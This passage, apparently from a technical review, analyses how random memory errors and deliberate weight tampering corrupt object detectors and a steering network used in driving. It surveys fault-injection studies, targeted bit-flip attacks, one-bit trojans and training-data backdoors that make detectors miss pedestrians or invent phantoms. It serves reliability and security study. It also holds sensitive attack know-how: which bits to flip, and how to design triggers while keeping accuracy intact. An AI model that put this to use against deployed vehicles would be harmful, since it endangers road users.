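An altered weight in the last layer affects one kind of output, such as the pedestrian score, while one in an early layer corrupts a feature that many later calculations use. For example, a simple edge filter multiplies one pixel by −1 and its right-hand neighbour by 1, then adds the results. The sum is zero on an evenly lit road but not at the outline of a pedestrian. If someone changes the −1 to 1, the filter adds the two pixels together and responds to any bright surface.

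The network applies the same filter at every position, so the error appears across the whole image. Each later layer combines neighbouring positions and mixes the faulty feature with sound ones. Galil and colleagues reversed the sign of one weight in a real edge filter, which made the output almost unrecognisable. Reversing two weights in the same filter can do less damage. In the two-pixel example, the filter still finds edges when both weights are reversed, but its output has the opposite sign.

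The layer can matter more than the size of the weight. In ShuffleNetV2, an image classifier, Galil and colleagues found that flipping the sign of the largest weight in the entire network reduced accuracy by only 0.13%, while flipping the sign of the largest weight in the first ten layers reduced it by 93.9%. This result qualifies the argument Hong, Frigo and colleagues made in *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019) that a sign flip is too small a change to do severe damage. They had tested every bit only in small networks that read handwritten digits.

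Some designs carry errors further than others. The pixel-labelling network has shortcuts that pass early features straight to late layers, and Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues found that errors travelled along them to the output. The network also rescales its features repeatedly, which can push an already very large value to infinity.

Transformers, a newer type of network, have "attention" layers in which each part of the image can draw on every other part. *Global Clipper* (Syed, Paulitsch and colleagues, 2024) notes that this can spread an error more widely than ordinary filters do, since they combine only nearby positions. But in the paper's tests, transformer detectors generally withstood bit flips better than those built from ordinary filters.

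Ko and colleagues appear to find the opposite, though much of the difference may come from model size. Their language models, which are also transformers, failed at bit-error rates 100 to 1,000 times lower than the image classifier ResNet-50 did. The larger language model has about 300 times as many weights as ResNet-50, so the same error rate flips about 300 times as many bits.

### Why most weight changes do nothing

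ReLU sets many features to zero, so altering a weight that multiplies one of them has no effect. It also blocks errors that make a sum more negative, since it outputs zero however large the error is. Hong and colleagues tested this by training the same small network with ReLU and with PReLU, a variant that lets negative values through. The share of weights with at least one damaging bit was 50% with ReLU and 99% with PReLU. ReLU does not protect against large positive errors, or against errors in the final layer, which has no ReLU after it.

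The 50% figure is consistent with most changes doing nothing, because Hong and colleagues counted a weight as vulnerable if flipping any one of its bits could cut accuracy by more than a tenth, and usually only the top exponent bit could. They conservatively estimated a 1.3% chance that a random bit flip in VGG16, a large image classifier, would do such damage.

Redundancy masks other errors, because several features often carry similar information and the rest can compensate for a faulty one. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues removed 99% of the weights from their pixel-labelling network with almost no loss of accuracy, which shows that most of them contributed little. The smaller network was more sensitive to each bit flip, though it had far fewer bits for accidental faults to hit.

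Finally, a change in a score doesn't affect which objects the detector reports unless the score crosses the confidence threshold. In the worked example, *w* can fall from 1.5 to just above 0.5 before the detector misses the pedestrian. Flipping the top fraction bit lowers *w* to 1.0 and the score from 0.88 to 0.73, so the detector still reports the pedestrian. But a distant pedestrian with *h* = 0.7 has a score of only 0.51 before the flip and 0.43 after it, so the detector misses that one. A small weight change can therefore pass a test on clear images and still make the detector miss the pedestrians who are hardest to see.

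### Why some detectors lose objects and others invent them

In *Hardware faults that matter* (2022), Qutub, Geissler and colleagues flipped random bits in three detectors. Harmful flips made all three miss real objects. They also added phantom objects in YOLOv3 and RetinaNet, but practically none in Faster R-CNN.

The number of candidate boxes probably explains part of this difference. RetinaNet scores about 100,000 boxes per image directly, so an error that lifts 0.1% of them above the threshold would produce about 100 false detections before duplicates are removed. Faster R-CNN first selects one or two thousand promising regions and classifies only those, so the same proportion would produce one or two.

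The scoring method may matter as well. RetinaNet uses a separate sigmoid for each object class, so an error can raise the "car" score without lowering any other. Other detectors use softmax, which makes the scores of all classes, including "background", add up to 1. An error that inflates the background score then suppresses every object at once. The background bias can have a strong effect. *Learning to Detect Objects with a 1 Megapixel Event Camera* (2020) sets it before training so that the detector gives every box a 99% probability of being empty. RetinaNet similarly starts each object score at about 0.01, with a bias of roughly −4.6. If tampering reset such a bias to zero, a box with no relevant features would score 0.5, enough to pass the 0.35 threshold of the Autoware detector described earlier.

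Raising the confidence threshold may not remove the phantoms, because a very large positive sum pushes the sigmoid's output almost to 1. In Qutub and colleagues' tests of YOLOv3, harmful bit flips in the weights raised the average confidence of all detections from between 0.5 and 0.65 to nearly 1.

A single flip can also make the detector confuse one object with another. Galil and colleagues reversed the sign of one weight in YOLOv8, which then missed a dog and reported a bird at the dog's tail. After a similar change, Mask R-CNN, a two-stage detector related to Faster R-CNN, still outlined the dog accurately but gave it the wrong class. In a car, a misclassification like this would leave the obstacle in the object list, but the prediction software might predict that a pedestrian labelled as a pole will stand still.

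## Experiments with random memory errors in object detectors

Engineers use fault injection to measure how often a flipped bit makes a full-sized detector miss a pedestrian or report one on an empty road, since the arithmetic of the flip explains only how these errors can happen. They flip a random bit, run the detector on an image, compare the result with the intact network's, and repeat the test thousands of times.

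Qutub and colleagues at Intel Labs and the Technical University of Munich counted missed objects and phantom objects separately. Their 2022 results cover an older generation of detectors, including YOLOv3 (2018) and the even older RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN. Studies of newer networks give less detail on the two kinds of error.

### Fifty thousand random flips

Qutub and colleagues tested six combinations of detector and image collection. They ran YOLOv3 on COCO (everyday photographs), KITTI (street scenes filmed from a car) and Lyft (recordings from the ride-hailing company's test cars). They ran Faster R-CNN on COCO and KITTI, and RetinaNet on COCO alone. For each combination, they used 1,000 images and made 50,000 single-bit flips in the weights and another 50,000 in the intermediate values that one layer passes to the next. The software restored each flipped bit after one image. All the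 numbers were in 32-bit floating-point format, and all the flips were in convolutional layers, which apply small filters across the image.

Bit flips in weights silently corrupted the results for 1.5% to 4.2% of images, while bit flips in intermediate values did so for 0.4% to 1.8%. Errors in weights probably do more damage because the network reuses each weight at every position in the image, whereas an intermediate value belongs to a single position.

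Nearly all the large errors from weight flips came from the top exponent bit. A random flip in a 32-bit number has a 1 in 32 (3.1%) chance of hitting that bit, which is close to the measured rates. The measured rates therefore mainly reflect how rarely a random flip hits that bit, and are a poor guide to what happens when one does.

The clearest comparison between the detectors is on KITTI, because Qutub and colleagues trained both YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN on its street scenes. The figures below are averages over the images for which a bit flip in a weight silently corrupted the detector's output.

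| Effect on a corrupted KITTI image | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Phantoms added | 59 | 0 |
| True detections lost | 22% | 30% |
| Share of the frame that phantoms cover | 81% | 0% |
| Average confidence, before and after | 0.52 and 1.00 | 0.88 and 0.89 |
| Average box size in pixels, before and after | 2,500 and 21,400 | 5,000 and 4,900 |

Memory errors in YOLOv3 filled an image with huge boxes, all with near-certain scores. When the errors were in Faster R-CNN, the boxes had ordinary sizes and scores, but almost a third of the objects were missing from the output.

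Qutub and colleagues relaxed their matching rules to separate phantoms from misplaced boxes. They found that on average no more than about three of the extra YOLOv3 boxes had only the wrong class or a shifted position, so nearly all of the 59 were real phantoms. The number varied widely between flips, and some produced as many as 1,000 boxes, the most the software allowed.

One puzzling figure for Faster R-CNN is that corrupted KITTI images reportedly lost, on average, 86% of the area that detected objects had covered. If the lost 30% of boxes had accounted for 86% of the area, the remaining boxes should have been much smaller, yet the average box size barely changed. The averages may cover different sets of images. The share of lost detections is safer to rely on.

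On COCO, the corrupted RetinaNet images gained seven phantoms and lost 4% of true detections. These small numbers also need careful interpretation because Qutub and colleagues used the confidence thresholds from each detector's original publication. RetinaNet's average confidence was only 0.11 before any bit flip, so most of its boxes would fail the Autoware detector's 0.35 threshold, and some of the changes they counted would never reach a car's tracker.

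### Counting corrupted images

The rates of silent corruption come from a measure that Qutub and colleagues devised and named IVMOD. Let FPᵢ and FNᵢ be the numbers of false positives and false negatives in test *i* with the intact network, and let FPᵢ′ and FNᵢ′ be the numbers after the flip. For *N* tests, the rate is

(1/*N*) × Σ *cᵢ*,

where *cᵢ* is 1 if FPᵢ′ ≠ FPᵢ or FNᵢ′ ≠ FNᵢ, and no infinite or undefined value appeared during the calculation. Otherwise *cᵢ* is 0. Tests that produced an infinity or a NaN go into a separate rate, which for weight flips was at most about 0.1%.

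To count the errors, Qutub and colleagues pair detected boxes with real objects so that the total overlap is as large as possible, regardless of confidence scores. A pair is valid only if the boxes overlap by at least 0.5 and the classes agree.

The measure compares totals, so it misses a bit flip that hides one pedestrian and reveals another, since both totals stay the same. It also counts a flip that removes a false alarm as corruption, which Qutub and colleagues accept as a minor flaw. Because the measure gives one missing car in the distance the same weight as a frame full of phantoms, they also report the number and size of the errors.

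### Why average precision misleads

Researchers usually score detectors by average precision. To calculate it, the software sorts the detections from all images by confidence and works down the list. At each step it computes precision, the share of detections so far that are correct, and recall, the share of real objects found so far. Average precision is the area under the smoothed curve of precision against recall, usually averaged over the object classes. AP50 counts a detection as correct if its overlap with a real object is at least 0.5.

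Average precision can exaggerate the damage from a memory error or hide it. As an example of exaggeration, suppose a test set has 1,000 images containing 1,000 cars in total, and a detector finds every car without a false alarm, for an average precision of 100%. A bit flip then adds 500 phantom cars to one image, all with higher confidence than any real car. The phantoms rank first, so precision never rises above 1,000/1,500, and average precision drops to 67% even though the detector's output is still perfect on 999 of the 1,000 images.

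Suppose instead that the 500 phantoms appear in 500 different images and have lower confidence than any real car. Every car then comes before the first phantom in the ranked list, so average precision stays at 100% even though half the images contain a phantom.

Qutub and colleagues found both distortions in their tests. With one random weight flip per image, YOLOv3's AP50 on KITTI fell from 89.4% to 34.4%, although detections changed in only 3.2% of the images. At 59 phantoms per image, 32 images with corrupted detections out of 1,000 would contain about 1,900 phantoms, nearly all ranked above the real objects.

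Faster R-CNN's AP50 score changed by no more than about 0.8%, although bit flips in the weights silently corrupted the output for 1.5% to 1.8% of images. Losing 30% of the objects in so few images removes only about half a percent of all detections. A small change in AP50 therefore doesn't rule out dangerous errors in individual images, such as a missed pedestrian.

Counting images suits a moving car better because its software must act on each frame as it arrives. But a count of separate images cannot show whether an error lasts long enough to get past the tracker.

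### Errors that last from frame to frame

*Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) kept each weight fault in place for 1,000 images because an altered weight persists. Qutub and colleagues similarly held one bit at 1 while running YOLOv3 on 126 consecutive video frames from the front camera of a Lyft car. If the bit was originally 0, this has the same effect as an unrepaired flip.

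The researchers tested 1,000 random memory errors in weights and 1,000 in intermediate values, all in exponent bits, then rescaled the results to represent a random choice among all 32 bits. To imitate a tracker, they counted a false or missing area as persistent if it covered a pixel in at least 10 of the last 15 frames. At 30 frames per second, 15 frames last half a second, which they estimated to be the critical time for reacting to a persistent false target. They allowed for movement by checking within 50 pixels of each point.

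A random weight fault had a 3% chance of creating a lasting phantom, and a 2.9% chance of creating one that covered more than 15% of the image. For faults in intermediate values, the chances were 1.8% and 0.9%. When the fault was in the top exponent bit of a weight, the chance of a lasting phantom was 96%, and the phantom area averaged more than 81% of the frame. A random fault has a 1 in 32 chance of hitting that bit, and 96% divided by 32 is 3%, so the top bit accounts for nearly all of the risk from weight faults.

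Lasting misses were much less likely, although the worst ones removed over 60% of the area that real objects had occupied. Three features of the test may have widened the gap between phantoms and misses:

- Qutub and colleagues ran only YOLOv3 on the video, and that detector is prone to phantoms. Faster R-CNN might have shown the opposite pattern.
- They tracked areas, not objects. If a giant phantom covers the spot where a pedestrian was, the spot doesn't count as empty. On KITTI, YOLOv3 lost 22% of its true detections, but only 2.5% of the area they had covered became empty.
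- They let a phantom continue through a frame in which it briefly vanished, but did not do the same for a miss.

The pixel rule is also more lenient than a real tracker. It counts different phantom boxes that cover the same pixel in successive frames as one persistent error, whereas a tracker that matches whole boxes might reject them as unrelated. The 96% figure therefore shows that the false output stayed in roughly the same place, but not that a tracker would accept it as an object or that a car would brake.

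### Particle beams and other detectors

Some engineers test the physical chip instead of a software copy of the network. They place the processor in a neutron beam, which causes the same kind of faults as natural radiation but far more often. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes such tests on graphics processors running YOLO and Faster R-CNN. It separates critical errors, which change the detections, from tolerable ones, which alter the output but not the detections.

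In the NVIDIA presentation *Diverse Redundancy & Testability*, Saxena (2021) reports neutron-beam tests equivalent to 2,000 years of natural exposure. Object detectors had a high rate of silent corruption when memory error correction was off, and none when it was on in both the main memory and the processor's own memory. Saxena adds that such protection doesn't catch every permanent fault. Beam tests simulate accidental errors realistically, but the neutrons hit weights, intermediate values and circuits alike, so the tests provide little information about errors in the weights in particular.

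In *Reliability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025) revisit an experiment they first published in 2019. They held single weight bits at 0 or 1 in Tiny YOLO, a small relative of YOLOv3, and ran the network on seven photographs. All the harmful faults were in exponent bits, which agrees with Qutub and colleagues. Detections in one crowded photograph were much more easily disrupted than in the rest. With a faulty weight, the network reported a single sheep in place of several horses. Ruospo and colleagues conclude that engineers must test each network separately, and that even an update to the weights could change the result, which is a problem for carmakers that retrain their networks often.

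### How much carries over to newer networks

In 2024, Syed and colleagues from the same Intel group extended the work to two transformer detectors, DINO-DETR and Lite-DETR. Random weight flips lowered DINO-DETR's AP50 on KITTI from 86.9% to 81.6%, a much smaller drop than YOLOv3's. As the earlier study showed, a small drop in average precision can hide serious misses. Single flips could still fill an image with phantom objects or erase its detections.

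The error rates in the two studies are not comparable. Syed and colleagues flipped only the nine highest bits of each number, so a random flip hit the top exponent bit about 3.6 times as often as in the 2022 tests. They also counted infinities and NaNs together with silent errors. Their combined rate does not show whether transformers tend to miss real objects or detect nonexistent ones, the distinction that matters most for predicting what a car would do.

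Two recent studies from the Politecnico di Torino use YOLOP, a driving network that detects vehicles, drivable road and lane lines at once. In *Early Reliability Assessment of AI-based Automotive Systems*, Hegde, Selvaraj and colleagues (2026) injected more than 7.14 million bit flips into YOLOP's weights and found that roughly 0.2% to 0.9% were critical. They judged the damage by lane keeping, so these percentages don't measure how many flips would hide a vehicle.

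Munir's (2026) master's thesis, *Reliability Analysis techniques for Deep Learning-Based Automotive Perception*, added random noise to single weights, whole rows and scattered groups. The noise affected lane lines most and detection confidence less. The patterned noise mostly distorted the shapes of lanes and road areas instead of removing detections. These results may differ from those of Qutub and colleagues partly because controlled noise changes a weight far less than a flip in the top exponent bit.

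Beyond these studies, there is little evidence. *Hardware Utilization and Inference Performance of Edge Object Detection Under Fault Injection* (2026) covers newer detectors such as YOLOv10 and YOLOv11s, but its "faults" are blurred, dark or distorted images, and the weights stay intact. Research on random weight faults also seems almost non-existent for lidar detectors and for bird's-eye-view networks, which merge data from several cameras, and often lidar, into a single map seen from above. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) reports that standard bird's-eye-view networks lost all detection ability when the lidar data disappeared, but this tested missing input rather than faulty weights.

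More of the recent work concerns image classifiers, which are simpler to score. *Vision Transformer Reliability Evaluation on the Coral Edge TPU* (Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues, 2025) tested six vision transformers in a neutron beam, none of them an object detector. Computing time is one obstacle to larger studies. In *TreeFI* (2026), a standard random test of the weights in six layers of a small transformer took about 101 hours. Choosing the samples according to the weights' values cut this to 16 hours, and similar savings could make large detectors easier to test.

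A car that uses a shorter number format may also have different odds of silent corruption from those Qutub and colleagues measured. *TERMon* (2026) includes tests with 8-bit floating-point weights, in which 13 of 18 randomly corrupted models kept nearly all their accuracy. The other five lost 73.8 percentage points, and in every harmful case the bit flips had produced NaNs, which software can easily find.

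### From random flips to deliberate ones

An attacker who edits a 32-bit model file can choose to flip a top exponent bit, so the relevant figure from the video test is the 96% for those bits rather than the 3% average over all bits.

The usual sample sizes show how easily random trials miss the worst case. Ruospo and colleagues used a standard formula to choose theirs. For a very large set of possible faults, it reduces to

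*n* ≈ *t*² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*e*²,

where *e* is the margin of error, *t* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, and *p* is the expected share of harmful faults, set to 0.5 when nobody knows it. With a margin of one percentage point, *n* is 9,604. That is enough to estimate the average harm in a layer with 302 million possible faults. But if only ten of those faults made the detector miss cyclists while leaving everything else intact, the chance of drawing even one of them would be about 0.03%. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) makes the same point about driver-assistance networks, where random sampling "rarely reaches" the few bits that meaningfully affect driving.

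Experiments with single flips also don't test combinations. An attacker might make several weight changes that are harmless separately but harmful together, or use a second change to cancel the side effects of the first. In *TERMon*, the same number of random flips caused either negligible or severe damage depending on which bits were flipped, which hints at how much the choice of bits matters.

The YOLOv3 tests produced more phantoms than misses because of what one very large weight does to that detector, so they don't show that misses would be hard for an attacker to cause. An attacker who wants a car to miss a pedestrian would look for smaller changes that lower the detector's scores for pedestrians, and would avoid covering 81% of the frame with false boxes, which even a simple plausibility check could catch.

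## Experiments that choose which weights to change

The damage from a few flips depends on which weights the attacker picks. In tests by Galil and colleagues, two chosen sign flips ruined ResNet-50, while 100,000 random ones often did little damage to a classifier. Ten chosen flips reduced accuracy by more than 60% in 43 of the 48 networks. ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, so 100,000 random flips have only a 0.4% chance of hitting any particular one.

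### How researchers find the influential weights

The first published method used gradients. A weight's gradient measures how much the network's error would change if the weight moved slightly. Training uses gradients to lower the error, and an attacker can use them to raise it. *Targeted Attack Against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to a 2019 attack by Rakin and colleagues, which combined a gradient ranking with a search in rounds. Each round keeps the most harmful bit flip it finds, and the next round starts from the damaged network. The method needs sample images and many runs of the network. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (extended version)* applies a related search to openpilot's driving network.

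Galil and colleagues replaced the search with a ranking that needs no images at all. They sort the weights by size and reverse the signs of the largest. A standard approximation explains why size is a reasonable guide. After training, the gradients are close to zero, so the effect of changing a weight by *d* depends mainly on how sharply the error curves around its current value. If *H* is that curvature, the error rises by about ½*Hd*². A sign flip changes a weight *w* by −2*w*, so the rise is about

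½ × *H* × (−2*w*)² = 2*Hw*².

If the curvature is similar across a layer, reversing the largest weights does the most damage. The approximation is most accurate for small changes, and reversing a large weight is a large change, so the main evidence for the ranking comes from the experiments.

Based on those experiments, Galil and colleagues flip weights only in the first ten layers, where errors spread furthest, and flip at most one weight per filter, so that the flips don't cancel each other. In ShuffleNetV2, five flips in the last ten layers reduced accuracy by only 0.17%.

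A second version of the method runs the network once, forwards and backwards, on random noise and adds gradient information to the ranking. With this version, a single flip cut the accuracy of an 8-bit ResNet-50 by 99.4%, while the version without that run needed eight flips for a similar result. Galil and colleagues give two figures, 5 and 11, for how many flips the 2019 search needed to ruin ResNet-50, so the comparison with that search is less clear. The ranking's main advantage may therefore be that it needs no data and almost no computing, rather than fewer flips. A defender can use the same ranking to decide which bits to protect first.

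### What one or two flips did to object detectors

Galil and colleagues then tried the data-free ranking on detectors, using photographs from COCO. They altered only the backbone, the layers that extract features. The figures below are AP50 scores.

| Detector | Intact | One flip | Two flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN with ResNet-50 backbone | 59% | 3% | 0% |
| Mask R-CNN with ResNet-101 backbone | 61% | 3% | 2% |
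| YOLOv8, segmentation version | 47% | 8% | 7% |

One flip reduced Mask R-CNN's score almost to zero, so a second could lower it only a little further. YOLOv8 did slightly better but still lost more than four-fifths of its score to one flip.

These scores don't measure how many objects the detectors missed. In the dog photograph described earlier, one flip made YOLOv8 miss the dog and report a bird, but Mask R-CNN only gave the dog the wrong class. A wrong class counts as a complete failure in AP50, even though a car using the detector would still register an obstacle of the right size in the right place. If most of Mask R-CNN's errors were like this, the fall from 59% to 3% would overstate how many obstacles it missed.

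Chosen bit flips can also delay a detector's output. In *Bit-Flip Induced Latency Attacks in Object Detection*, Sistla et al. (2025) targeted the step that removes duplicate boxes. This step compares boxes with one another, so its workload grows quickly when altered weights produce more candidates. They report that 31 flips, chosen using part of a validation set, increased latency by up to 71.6 milliseconds, or 20.4 times. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers about a metre in that time, so even otherwise correct boxes would be slightly out of date.

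### Changes that leave ordinary accuracy intact

Damage this crude is easy to notice. Causing one chosen error while the rest of the output stays normal is a harder selection problem.

In an early attempt, *T-BFA*, Rakin, He and colleagues (2020) flipped 27 of the 88 million weight bits in ResNet-18, a small image classifier. The network then labelled every hen in the test images as a goose, but its overall accuracy was only 59.35%. Bai and colleagues measured 69.5% for an intact 8-bit ResNet-18, so the attack probably lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points.

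Bai and colleagues narrowed the target from a whole class to a single image. They treat each stored bit as a variable that can be 0 or 1 and look for the bits that minimise

*L*₁ + λ*L*₂, with at most *k* flips.

Here *L*₁ is small when the network gives the chosen image the wrong label the attacker wants, *L*₂ is the network's error on a set of ordinary images, and λ sets how much the attacker cares about keeping the labels of those ordinary images correct. (This λ is unrelated to the penalty for a miss in the threshold rule.) The attack changes only last-layer weights that feed the scores of the true class and the attacker's chosen class, so the other classes' scores stay the same.

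The attack succeeded on all 1,000 images tested, targeted one at a time. On the 8-bit ResNet-18, it took an average of 7.37 bit flips and lowered accuracy on other images from 69.50% to 69.41%. By comparison, retraining the last layer without limiting the number of changes altered about 277,000 bits and lowered accuracy by ten percentage points.

The result varies with the network and the task. VGG, a much wider classifier, needed about 70 flips. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, the attack on an 8-bit ResNet took fewer than six flips but lowered accuracy from 92.16% to 88.20%, so side effects were evidently harder to limit there.

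An error on one exact image would rarely matter in driving, because a moving camera never records the same picture twice and a tracker ignores most single-frame errors. Bai and colleagues measured success on the chosen image itself, so their results don't show whether the error would persist despite the small differences between video frames. Their experiment is relevant here mainly because it shows how selective a handful of flips can be.

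An attacker who can influence training can reduce the number of flips further. In *One-bit Flip is All You Need*, Dong, Qiu and colleagues (2023) train two versions of a network together, a normal one and one that misclassifies a chosen image, while making their stored bits as similar as possible. The developer releases the normal version. Flipping one bit, on average, then turns it into the malicious version, which the paper illustrates with a stop sign. The released network contains no error for an acceptance test to find, and its checksum is genuine. But the attacker needs access to both the training and, later, the memory of the deployed computer.

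### Patching a steering network while it runs

An attack that uses a trigger doesn't depend on one exact image. In *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Costales, Mao and colleagues created backdoors activated by a trigger by overwriting weights in the memory of a running program. To calculate the new values beforehand, they used gradients to select a small set of weights, then retrained only those on normal images and copies with the trigger added.

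One of their four test networks predicts a steering angle from a road image. Its 2.1 million weights come from a model that other researchers had trained, and the images come from the online school Udacity's self-driving dataset. The attack was meant to make the network predict a right turn of 0.8 radians, or 46 degrees, when a trigger, a 64-pixel pattern, appeared in the upper-left corner of the 100-by-100-pixel image. With ten neighbouring weights changed in each of its ten layers, the network predicted this turn on 99.7% of triggered images. Its accuracy on normal images rose from 98.1% to 98.6%, apparently because the original model still benefited from extra training.

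Both percentages depend on a very generous standard, because Costales and colleagues count any angle within 30 degrees of the target as correct. A triggered prediction between about 16 and 76 degrees to the right therefore counts as a success, and a third of triggered images already met that standard before the attack. On normal images, an error of 25 degrees would also count as correct steering. The experiment shows that changing about 100 weights can turn the steering sharply when the trigger appears, but it doesn't show that the car would otherwise drive as before.

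Costales and colleagues used a CIFAR-10 classifier to test how much the choice of weights matters. They compared three ways of picking 250 weights to change in each of four layers, about 0.002% of the network, and used the same retraining each time.

| How they picked the weights | Success with the trigger | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Random blocks of neighbouring weights | 82.5% | 89.0% |
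| Blocks with the largest gradients | 90.8% | 91.0% |
| Scattered weights with the largest gradients | 92.8% | 92.2% |

The intact classifier scored 95.0%, so even the best selection noticeably reduced accuracy. The random blocks also did fairly well, unlike random sign flips. The choice of weights matters less with retraining because the attacker can set each selected weight to whatever value helps, whereas a flip offers only one alternative value.

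### A backdoor from one flipped bit

*TBT* (2019) described the first backdoor that an attacker inserts into a deployed network by flipping bits. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, USENIX Security, 2025) reports that earlier methods of this kind needed roughly ten to a hundred flips and all targeted networks with short integer weights. Li and colleagues reduced the number to one flip in classifiers with 32-bit weights.

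Earlier attackers fixed a trigger, then searched for bits to flip that would make the network respond to it. Li and colleagues first pick a weight in the last layer that a single bit flip can enlarge without noticeably harming accuracy, then use gradients to design a trigger that strongly activates the feature feeding that weight.

In their example, the flip changes a weight from 0.75 to 1.5. In an ordinary image the feature is 0.1, so its contribution to the target class rises from 0.075 to 0.15, which is too little to change the answer. The trigger raises the feature to 10, so the contribution becomes 15. The feature feeds the other classes through smaller weights, so the target class gets the highest score. They avoid flipping the top exponent bit because that would make the weight so large that the damage would show on every image.

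Across four image datasets, the trigger worked 99.6% of the time on average, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by 0.06 percentage points. On German traffic signs, the dataset closest to driving, the trigger worked 99.35% of the time and accuracy fell by 0.16 points from 90.85%, or about 19 more misread signs in a test set of roughly 12,000. When Li and colleagues adapted the 2019 method to the same 32-bit network, it needed more than 2,000 flips and lowered accuracy by 4.8 points.

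Many vehicle computers instead run 8-bit networks, in which flipping one bit of a weight can produce a different set of values. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* reports a one-flip backdoor for quantised networks, which store their weights in such short formats, so switching formats would not by itself rule out the attack.

Li and colleagues flip only one bit, but they need the complete weights to choose it and to design the trigger. The other narrow attacks require similar knowledge.

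| Study | Access to the network | Images the attacker needs | When the error appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | All weights and their places in memory, and a way to flip any bit | The chosen image and, for the large classifiers, 512 ordinary ones | On the chosen image |
| Dong and colleagues | Control of training, then a way to flip about one bit | The chosen image and a small set of ordinary ones | On the chosen image, after the flip |
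| Costales and colleagues | All weights, and administrator rights on the computer that runs them | Some training data (1% was enough for the steering network) | When the trigger is in the image |
| Li and colleagues | All weights, code on the same computer, and a way to flip one bit | 1,024 ordinary images | When the trigger is in the image |

For the steering network, 1% of the data is fewer than 350 road images, which anyone with a dashboard camera could collect. Learning the weights and finding a way to change them is much harder. The low flip counts matter only to an attacker who must rely on memory faults, because an attacker with administrator rights, as in Costales and colleagues' study, can overwrite the weights directly.

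### Backdoors that make detectors lose or invent objects

*ODPure* (2026) proposes a way to remove backdoors from detectors. It distinguishes three effects of a trigger: a missed object ("disappearance"), a phantom object where the attacker chooses ("generation") and a wrong label on an accurate box ("misclassification").

*BadDet* (2022) was the first study of such backdoors. It gives the example of a false "person" on a highway that makes self-driving cars brake and causes an accident. *BadDet* and later studies create the backdoor by altering the images or labels used to train the detector.

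*Mask-based Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection* (2024) shows how the training labels determine the type of error. To make objects disappear, the researchers put a trigger inside an object's box and delete that box from the labels, so the detector learns to treat an object with the trigger as background. To create phantoms, they place triggers elsewhere in the image and add a labelled box around each one. The disappearance method produces conflicting training examples when objects overlap, because part of the trigger then lies inside the box of a neighbouring object that the detector should still report. A similar conflict might arise on a road if one pedestrian in a crowd carried the trigger.

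Deleting or adding boxes leaves evidence that a careful reviewer of the training data could find. Cheng, Hu and Cheng (2023), in *Attacking by Aligning*, avoided leaving that evidence by altering only the images and keeping every label unchanged. By altering 5% of the COCO training images, they made detectors miss real objects and detect nonexistent ones with a success rate above 92%.

All these results come from training, not from directly editing a finished detector's weights. They are still relevant to weight tampering, because an attacker in the supply chain could replace the genuine weight file with one containing the backdoored weights. They show that a detector can be made to miss a hazard or report a phantom obstacle on demand while otherwise working normally, but they don't show how few weights an attacker would have to change. Training normally adjusts a large share of the weights,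 so these backdoors suit an attacker who can replace the file much better than one who can flip only a few bits.

The distinction also affects how a developer might discover the tampering. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) warns that direct changes to the weights may leave no clear sign in the training data. They can also survive later fine-tuning or compression, so a carmaker that adapts a supplier's model to its own cameras might not erase the backdoor.

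Direct editing has made more progress outside object detection. *Backdoor in Seconds* (2024) shows how to edit a backdoor into large pre-trained vision models without training or the original data. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents can edit visually triggered backdoors into vision-language models, which answer questions about images, again without training. Detectors have received less attention, which *DETOUR* (2026), another study of detector backdoors, attributes to the added difficulty of controlling both the position and the class.

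Triggers may also work less well on a road than in an image file. *BadDet+* (2026) cites earlier work in which triggers drawn into images, as in *BadDet*, generalised poorly to physical objects such as traffic signs. Adding pictures of real triggers to the training data improved the results. Other researchers have used a basketball as the trigger, or a particular T-shirt to make detectors miss people. *DETOUR* compares attacks by whether the trigger works at any position and from several fields of view, which both matter when a car drives towards the trigger.

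### From image classifiers to driving detectors

Of the attacks tested on classifiers, those that cause crude damage carry over best to driving detectors. Detectors often use the same feature-extracting layers as classifiers, and Galil and colleagues ruined Mask R-CNN by altering only those layers. A driving detector with similar layers is probably just as fragile. The researchers also found no clear relation between a classifier's size and its vulnerability, so a larger network would not be an obvious protection.

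The narrow attacks are harder to transfer to detectors. Bai, Dong and Li and their colleagues all attack the last layer of a classifier, which produces one set of scores for the whole image. In many detectors, the corresponding layer applies the same weights at every position. A change that lowers the pedestrian score for one person would affect every other pedestrian in view, so the attacker would have to find weights that separate the intended victim from the rest.

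A trigger could provide that separation, because it activates its feature only where it appears. By the logic of the one-flip attack, enlarging the weight between that feature and the pedestrian score might produce a phantom pedestrian at the trigger's position. To make a real pedestrian disappear, an attacker must instead push the score below the confidence threshold. Li and colleagues' experiments raise the score of a chosen class, so they are less informative about misses than about phantoms or wrong labels.

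The published success rates also come from favourable conditions. Li and colleagues' traffic-sign images measure 32 by 32 pixels, each shows one sign that fills much of the frame, and software blends the trigger into the pixels. *ControlLoc* reports that an attack must succeed in 98% of consecutive frames to get past a tracker. Li and colleagues' 99.35% would exceed that only if it held for a printed trigger that grows, tilts and changes brightness as the car approaches. The steering-network experiment concerns driving more directly, but it used recorded images with the trigger always in the same corner, and the network's wrong outputs never controlled a car.

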